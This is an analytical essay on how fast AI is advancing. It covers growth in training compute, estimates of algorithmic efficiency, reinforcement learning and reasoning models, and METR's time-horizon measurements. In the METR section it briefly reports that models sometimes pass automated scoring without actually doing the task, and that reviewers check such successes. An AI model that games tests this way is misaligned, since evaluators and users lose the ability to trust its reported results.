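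The total stock of AI chips also grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022, according to Stanford HAI, and reached 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The stock could grow faster than sales for a while because the count started near zero. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock must eventually grow at the same rate, since recent purchases make up most of it. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity rose 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, which suggests that the stock's growth has largely slowed to that rate. Capacity for running AI agents rose faster, 4.6-fold, on an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips.

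The blog post *How fast AI is moving* (2026) quotes Musk as later giving the same factor of ten every six months for "dedicated AI compute" and then calling it "almost a 100x improvement per year". The word "improvement" makes a count of chips sound like a measure of how good AI is.

Training runs cannot keep growing faster than the supply of chips, as they have so far. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and new capacity grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of new capacity doubles each year. A share that starts at 1% would reach 100% within seven years. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to be constrained sooner, because their total compute is growing faster than the world's and they may hold a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. After that, their growth would depend on the pace of chip production, in an industry already spending almost $1 trillion a year.

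### How to measure better methods

Training compute does not measure improvements in methods and data, which let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Researchers express this algorithmic progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute $C$ to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs only $C/3$, the gain is 3.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how a company could measure its own efficiency gain. In 2026 the company trains a model with $3\times10^{25}$ FLOP. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it calculates that they would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the model's performance, an efficiency gain of about 3.3 times.

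Outsiders rarely have such curves, so they fit a formula to published results. The best-known estimate is by Ho and colleagues (2024), who used hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and a formula in which performance depends on model size, data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.83-fold gain per year, and put the total gain at about 22,000-fold.

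A weakness of this approach is that newer models also tend to be much larger, so the formula can count an advantage of size as an advantage of date. Correcting for that may reduce the total by about a factor of ten, according to work by Whitfill cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In that paper, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment.

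### Gains that depend on scale

The researchers started with a small modern Transformer and replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over an older type of network called an LSTM (long short-term memory), but the measured total was only 7.9-fold because the improvements overlap. Even after adding generous published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and mixture-of-experts designs, they reached only about 76-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

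Comparing the networks at different scales revealed most of the missing gain. The LSTM's loss fell more slowly with compute than the Transformer's, so the gap widened as compute grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach one level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

The algebra is short. Suppose the old method's reducible loss is $aC^{-p}$ and the new method's is $bC^{-q}$, with $q$ larger than $p$. The gain $f$ is the factor by which the new method can cut its compute and still match the old one:

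$$b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-q} = a\,C^{-p}, \quad \text{so} \quad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/q} C^{\,1-p/q}$$

The efficiency gain from a new method is the same at every level of compute if its scaling exponent equals the old method's. If the new method has a steeper scaling curve, the gain grows as a power law in compute, so it increases every year that developers build larger models, even without further inventions.

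Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOP, their figure for a typical 2023 budget. At that budget, switching from LSTMs to Transformers raised efficiency 352-fold. Moving from OpenAI's 2020 advice on model size to DeepMind's 2022 advice gave a further 3.7-fold gain, and everything else gave 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

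This is a long extrapolation from networks of at most 29 million parameters, and a small change in the LSTM's exponent would alter the total considerably. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the ICML conference website gives 6,930-fold, more than twice the current figure. The yearly rates are closer than the totals. Over the same eleven years, 22,000-fold is about 2.5-fold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for the current figure.

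The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on the baseline. In a hypothetical series of Transformers with the same mixture-of-experts design, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency rises about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Anyone quoting a rate of algorithmic progress should therefore name the baseline.

Davidson argues that this distortion is small when a company compares its new methods with those of the year before, because compute has had little time to grow. In his example, retraining the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget lowers the gain from about 3.3 to 2.5. His argument seems right for a single year, but the distortion is much larger for estimates that reach back to 2012, such as Ho and colleagues'.

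### Better data or better models

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, experimented with training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and found that data was the larger source of progress. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The text ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and uses a trained classifier to pick useful pages.

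Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different text, so Patel and Han scored them on ten relatively easy benchmarks. At a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data raised scores as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and better model recipes as much as 3.7 times. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

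The experiments used very little compute, about one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's. Patel and Han think that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also warn against dismissing work on model design, much of which made large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. An experiment at fixed compute doesn't measure that benefit. They tested only public recipes and data, so the leading companies' private methods may have improved faster.

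The result helps explain why the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues accounted for falls short of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain by a factor of 6.5. Better data is a plausible source of much of that gap, but the periods do not match well enough to calculate its share.

### How fast effective compute grows

Effective compute multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency. The table combines fivefold growth in training compute with several estimates of that gain.

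| Source of the efficiency estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Growth in effective compute a year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain, training compute alone | 1.0 | 5 | 17 months |
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | 1.9 | 9 | 12 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 | 10 | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 | 14 | 10 months |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4 | 20 | 9 months |
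| Rumours that Davidson mentions | 10 | 50 | 7 months |

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares several estimates of algorithmic progress, including Amodei's guess of "maybe" fourfold a year. Davidson does not vouch for the rumours of tenfold yearly efficiency gains. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the true rate could be tenfold a year or more, while stressing that all the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions.

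Effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for efficiency, grew about tenfold a year in the years before 2026. Musk's remarks in October 2024 and January 2026 about AI getting ten times better each year match that rate if "better" refers to effective compute. Tenfold growth in six months would require efficiency to improve 20-fold a year on top of the growth in training compute.

The two factors in this product are linked. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured gain in efficiency appeared only because developers kept building larger models. A halt in spending would therefore slow both factors, and effective compute would grow much more slowly than one would expect from the efficiency column.

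### Catching up and falling prices

Progress is much faster when the goal is to match an ability that an earlier model already had. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, tracked the smallest amount of training compute that any model from 2023 to 2025 had needed to reach each level of capability. That amount fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The upper end of that range is a tenfold fall in under seven months, close to Musk's figure.

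Multiplying this rate by the growth in training compute would be wrong. A developer who is catching up knows that the goal is achievable, and can train a small model on a larger model's answers without counting the larger model's compute. The developer of the most capable model has no better model to learn from. The estimate also includes improvements made after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes.

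Prices behave similarly, because they too measure the cost of reaching a fixed level. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes another 2025 paper by Gundlach and co-authors, *Price of Progress*, which estimated from the prices of open models that efficiency improves about threefold a year. That estimate excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. Including the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip performance per dollar gives a fall in price of about 4.5-fold a year, or tenfold in a year and a half. Altman's figure was tenfold in one year. Competition may explain part of the difference, since Altman was describing what customers pay, and companies can cut prices by accepting lower profits.

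Even if Altman's rate is correct, it describes how quickly an existing ability gets cheaper. Suppose a model cannot work out a complicated tax return in January, and its developer cuts the price to a tenth by December. A customer can then ask ten times as many questions for the same money, but the model still cannot work out the tax return.

Lower costs help the best models indirectly, because a developer can afford to run more experiments or let a model work longer on each problem. But how much the results improve has to be measured separately.

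### From compute to loss

The next table applies the loss laws to three annual growth rates: Musk's hundredfold, tenfold for effective compute, and fivefold for training compute alone. For the reducible loss, it uses exponents from 0.10 to 0.178, the range researchers have found since 2022. The last column uses DeepMind's 0.155.

| Growth in compute a year | Fall in total loss, 2020 law | Fall in reducible loss | Time to halve reducible loss |
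|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 21% | 37% to 56% | 1.0 years |
| 10-fold | 11% | 21% to 34% | 1.9 years |
| 5-fold | 8% | 15% to 25% | 2.8 years |

Musk's rate is 20 times the measured growth in training compute, but it would halve the reducible loss less than three times as fast. Reducible loss depends on compute raised to a small power, so exaggerating compute growth causes a much smaller error in the predicted loss. People can therefore use a wrong compute figure for years without getting an obviously absurd forecast of loss.

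The middle row is the most generous reading of the evidence, because it treats every gain in efficiency as extra compute for a modern Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues measured their 3,360-fold gain against an LSTM, but DeepMind's formula already describes Transformers with a good balance of parameters and data, so only the 2.6-fold gain from other improvements would add to it. Patel and Han started from GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so their experiment is a better basis for a tenfold yearly rate, but they measured benchmark scores instead of loss. For the years before the unusually fast improvement of 2026, the true fall was probably between the second and third rows.

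### Amodei's sentence

Taken literally, Amodei's statement that capability rises exponentially with computing power means that capability doubles with each fixed addition of compute. If it doubled when training compute rose from $10^{25}$ to $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, it would double again at $3\times10^{25}$. By Grok 4's $5\times10^{26}$, it would have doubled 49 times, an increase of more than 500 trillion-fold. No scaling law predicts anything like this, and Amodei surely did not mean the statement literally.

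The scaling laws alone do not imply the looser reading, that capability grows exponentially over time. That reading also assumes, among other things, that spending keeps rising. Amodei goes on to say that if the scaling laws "continue for only a year or two longer", AI will probably reach the level he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". But the laws could hold perfectly and AI could still make no progress if training budgets stopped growing. At the recent rate of growth, training runs would cost about 12 times as much in two years.

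He also needs a scale for capability. On one simple scale, capability doubles whenever the reducible loss halves. With DeepMind's exponent, it would then grow by a factor of $5^{0.155}$, or 1.28, in a year when compute grows fivefold, and by $10^{0.155}$, or 1.43, in a year when effective compute grows tenfold. This growth is exponential, but even at the faster rate, capability would take six and a half years to grow tenfold. On Altman's logarithmic scale the same progress would be linear, and on other scales it could be much faster.

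Amodei's claim is therefore best read as a historical one, that developers have increased effective compute exponentially, that loss has fallen predictably as they did so, and that models have become much more capable. Good evidence supports the first two parts, although "over a decade" slightly overstates the age of laws whose first large tests date from 2017. The third part is also true, but we would have to measure capability itself to know how fast it grew and whether the growth was exponential.

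## 2024 to 2026: gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can also make a model more capable without lowering its loss. Since 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come from two methods that the pretraining laws don't cover: reinforcement learning, a stage after pretraining that rewards a model for right answers, and letting the model write more before it answers.

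In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model from the same year.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students | 12% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 51% | 77% |
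| MMLU exam questions | 88% | 91% |

The gains were largest in mathematics, where a program can easily check the answer, and small on MMLU, where GPT-4o had little room to improve. When people compared answers to open-ended questions, they strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics and coding, but not for some writing tasks.

### How a model learns to reason

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical method. The model attempts the same mathematics problem 16 times, writing up to about 12,000 tokens of working each time. Each attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and the training program compares it with the average for the group of $G$ attempts:

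$$a_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so $a_i$ is 0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. The program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody grades the individual steps, but over many problems the model learns methods that tend to produce right answers. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the first was failing.

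If all 16 attempts fail, every $a_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries fails all 16 about 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore still depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

Reinforcement learning also extracts little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the text supplies the correct next token at every position, whereas in reinforcement learning a model may generate thousands of tokens and receive only a single score of right or wrong. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, he uses this to help explain why the method needs so much compute.

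DeepMind's formula predicts a model's loss using only its number of parameters and pretraining tokens. It therefore gives the same loss for two models built on the same pretrained network, even if one has had months of reinforcement learning and the other has had none.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

The clearest evidence of this gap comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, who led the work on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, compared models by their pretraining loss and by their score on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures.

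| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Anthropic measures loss on different text, so its losses are not comparable with OpenAI's, but the same pattern appears among its own models.

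The clearest example is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained to a much lower loss but did not make a reasoning model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, so GPT-4.5's advantage of about 0.027 equalled more than a year of progress. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest capability score.

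Its lower loss still seems to have helped, since it scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. Faisal reports Kaplan's summary that a model's loss usually sets a minimum for its capability but not a maximum.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Developers also change other things after pretraining, and Claude 3.6 gained three points over Claude 3.5 before Anthropic had released a reasoning model. Reasoning models also write much longer answers, which improves their scores but makes each use more expensive. The index has no true zero, so the 22 points cannot be converted into a multiple of GPT-4o's capability.

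### Two ways to spend more compute

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included two charts of accuracy on AIME, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to answer (inference compute, or test-time compute). Both charts had logarithmic horizontal axes, and the points on each lay close to a straight line. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that such a line means steady gains require exponentially more compute.

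OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord estimated that each covered a factor of about 100. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. In a later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3, accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold. That is 15.5 points for each tenfold increase, close to the rate for reinforcement learning in the first chart.

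Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that the training axis on the chart of OpenAI's AIME scores must show only the compute used for reinforcement learning. If it showed all training compute, the lowest points would be models that OpenAI had barely begun to pretrain, and those would be unlikely to score 25% on AIME.

A model can also use more inference compute to make more attempts at a problem instead of longer ones. On AIME, the same o1 model scored 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a separate scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. A reasoning model's score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how much compute the model used.

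### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues made the first large attempt to find a scaling law for reinforcement learning, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time. Most of their experiments trained a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that were correct, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate $R$ followed an S-shaped curve:

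$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning and $R_0$ is the starting pass rate. $A$ is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited training. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

For the method they recommend, called ScaleRL, $B$ was about 2. At that value, the formula gives:

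| Compute relative to the midpoint | Share of the total gain achieved |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 99% |
| 100 times | 99.99% |

Two tenfold increases, from a tenth of the midpoint to ten times the midpoint, deliver almost everything. The next one is nearly worthless.

The team had tried a power law, but the S-curve gave more stable fits. The two are closely related. When $C$ is much larger than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the formula simplifies to

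$$A - R \approx (A - R_0)\left(\frac{C_{\text{mid}}}{C}\right)^{B}$$

so the distance to the ceiling shrinks as a power of compute, just as reducible loss does in pretraining. But the exponent is very different. With $B$ at 2, ten times the compute removes 99% of the remaining distance, while in pretraining it removes about a third of the reducible loss at most. Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems therefore pays off quickly and then stops paying.

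Performance may level off well short of perfection. The ceiling for ScaleRL with the 8-billion-parameter model was a pass rate of 0.61 (±0.02). The ceiling depends on the model, method and data, and developers can raise it by changing them. Calculating the model's final probabilities more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one experiment, but made little difference once the other parts of ScaleRL were in place. Allowing longer answers slowed the early gains but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling, and overtook the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

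This also makes short experiments risky to interpret, since some methods that led at small budgets had lower ceilings and fell behind later.

The curve predicted the longest run well. The team fitted it to the first 50,000 hours of chip time and forecast the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. For the larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and forecast up to 45,000. Both forecasts extrapolated less than threefold, compared with ten-thousandfold in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss.

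In a simpler formula, the pass rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute, with no ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) treats this as an approximation to the S-curve, useful because most training runs end long before the plateau. Both formulas fitted its experiments almost perfectly. Their forecasts were highly reliable in mathematics up to twice the compute used for fitting, but less so for coding and planning. Because both formulas fit so well and only the S-curve has a ceiling, the data do not yet show where the ceiling is.

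| Relation | What ten times the compute does | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Power law in reducible loss | Removes 21% to 34% of what is left | A floor on loss that researchers cannot locate precisely |
| Accuracy against the logarithm of compute | Adds the same number of points each time | Must fail before 100% |
| S-curve in pass rate | Adds little, then a lot, then little | A ceiling that varies with model, method and data |

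The pretraining laws also compare models of many sizes, while each curve in Khatri and colleagues' paper follows one model through one training run. The paper gives no formula for how the ceiling changes with the model's size or pretraining compute.

### The case that the gains are running out

Reinforcement learning compute is one of the few quantities in the field that has grown tenfold in a few months. Khatri and colleagues report that it increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which xAI released about five months apart in 2025.

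Ord argues that this was possible only because reinforcement learning budgets started so small. He guesses that o1's reinforcement learning used roughly 1% as much compute as its pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Rise in the total from the next tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.09-fold |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8-fold |
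| 1 | 2 | 5.5-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increase raises total training compute by 9%, and the third multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Beyond that point, reinforcement learning compute cannot grow much faster than total training compute. If the total keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has in recent years, a tenfold increase would take about 17 months.

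This part of Ord's argument is arithmetic and hard to dispute, but his estimate of how much the extra compute improves performance is much weaker. He calculates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next, about a hundredfold in pretraining compute, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. He starts from estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. He then doubles the orders of magnitude from three to six, because the reinforcement learning line on OpenAI's chart was half as steep as the inference line. If better methods made the reinforcement learning line twice as steep, the required increase would fall from a millionfold to a thousandfold.

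Ord also argues that most of the gains come from longer answers, which users pay for. His essay from earlier that month, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed to be the model it was built from. Kaplan's nearly equal losses for the two models fit that assumption. For each test, Ord estimated how well Claude 3.7 would do if its answers were as short as its predecessor's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to longer answers.

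| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens. A developer pays for training once, but the extra tokens add to the cost of every question.

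The split between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning depends partly on how the gains are counted, because the extra tokens were useful only after reinforcement learning had taught the model to use them. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the gains to each. They compared the older model to Claude 3.7 with reasoning switched off, but Ord notes that even without reasoning, Claude 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model.

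### The case that they can continue

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a rising cost per task may only mean that the tasks are getting bigger. It proposes comparing the cost of an AI's work with the cost of having a person do it. Suppose that a model spends $5 on a job for which a person would charge $50, and its successor spends $50 on a job for which a person would charge $500. Inference spending per job has risen tenfold, but the AI still costs a tenth as much as the person, and the developer could repeat the increase. If the successor instead spent $50 on the original job, it would cost as much as the person.

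The distinction is a good one, and Ord's percentages do not address it because they come from tests with a fixed set of questions. But the Redwood Research post illustrates its argument with invented data, and its author only "suspects" that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind. He names as a likely exception the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on spending far more relative to human cost. A commenter on the post suggests checking whether inference costs are doubling faster than the length of task that models can complete.

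In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* accepted much of Ord's reasoning but argued that he might have overstated his two main claims, that the gains add a lasting cost to every answer and that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. The evidence on reinforcement learning is thin because the slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the budget. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL improved more than twice as fast as GRPO, an older method, though the experiments used much less compute than OpenAI did.

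Epoch AI also found that the cost of a given result falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI's overall estimate is a very rough five- to tenfold a year, and it warns that cheap models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. Like Altman's price claim, this estimate describes how quickly existing abilities get cheaper. It is evidence against the worry that reasoning will stay expensive, but it doesn't establish that the best models will keep improving.

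Most evidence from the rest of 2026 goes against Ord's gloomier conclusion that developers may have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He had assumed that progress in pretraining had stalled, but Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Faisal also reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than $10^{26}$ FLOP. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the figure includes reinforcement learning, Anthropic made large gains without the enormous amounts of compute Ord thought necessary.

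Reinforcement learning may also have raised the pace of progress more than once. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of its index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that this acceleration was mainly OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one in late 2025. He asks whether each acceleration came from the company's adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning. Many people instead attribute the later one to AI's growing help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, each company has sped up once and has so far kept the faster pace, but there is no reason to expect another speed-up from the same source.

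None of this evidence establishes a scaling law. Khatri and colleagues describe finding one that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement learning data together as a natural next step. Until then, a developer who knows a model's loss can predict roughly how good it will be after pretraining, but not how much reinforcement learning and longer answers will add, or when those gains will slow.

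## 2025 to 2026: measuring capability growth directly

Evaluators have no formula for calculating what a model can do from its compute or loss, so they have tried to measure capability growth directly. The debate over how fast capability is growing now relies mostly on two measures: the time horizon, measured in hours, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, measured in points.

### How METR measures a time horizon

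METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measures it with tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has clear instructions and a result that a program can check. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel.

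METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals with an average of about five years' experience and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4). According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these times are probably longer than an expert would need at work, because people hired for one task know little about the project it comes from. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new recruit or a freelancer could do in two hours.

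The AI model then attempts the same tasks six times each, using software tools. Reviewers check suspicious successes, since models sometimes pass the automated scoring without doing the work. The time the model takes is not part of the calculation.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

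where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

Even among tasks about as long as a model's 50% time horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended.

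### From seven months to about four

In 2025, METR first estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line. Wang announced his seven-month "law" the following month, but METR's doubling applies to the length of well-specified software tasks that models can complete, not to AI capabilities in general.

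Growth has since been faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months. METR's estimates for individual models show a similar pace:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
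| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew sixfold in nine months, a doubling every 3.5 months. METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, so these figures come from slightly different sets of tasks. The difference probably matters little, because METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new set and most results fell within the earlier margins of error.

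To convert a doubling time into the time for a tenfold increase, one multiplies it by 3.32, the base-two logarithm of ten.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025) | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| 4 months (the recent trend) | 8-fold | 13 months |
| 3.5 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5) | 11-fold | 12 months |
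| 1.8 months (Musk's remark about compute, 2024) | 100-fold | 6 months |

The length of software task that the best models completed half the time grew roughly tenfold between early 2025 and early 2026. No other measure of capability comes as close to the tenfold claim. This growth matches Musk's "10 times better per year" if "better" means able to do longer programming tasks, but it falls short of a tenfold gain every six months.

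The time horizon and effective compute both grew about tenfold a year, probably by coincidence. Effective compute was also growing at that rate in the early 2020s, when the time horizon was only tripling each year. Something else must have changed, and the obvious candidate is the shift to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

### Why the newest models are hard to place

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier was 50 minutes, so the interval implies growth of about sixfold to eightyfold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

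The range is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. To locate the 50% point, an evaluator needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the collection, so few tasks were left to set an upper limit. The newsletter Understanding AI concluded that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact, and quoted METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

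Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Only five of the 31 long tasks in the January collection had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Errors in the human task times affect the estimated growth rate less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change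 the doubling time, but one that grows with task length does. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update uses much longer tasks than before, and Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. It also includes open-ended tasks, which are hard to score because no program can decide whether the work is good. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

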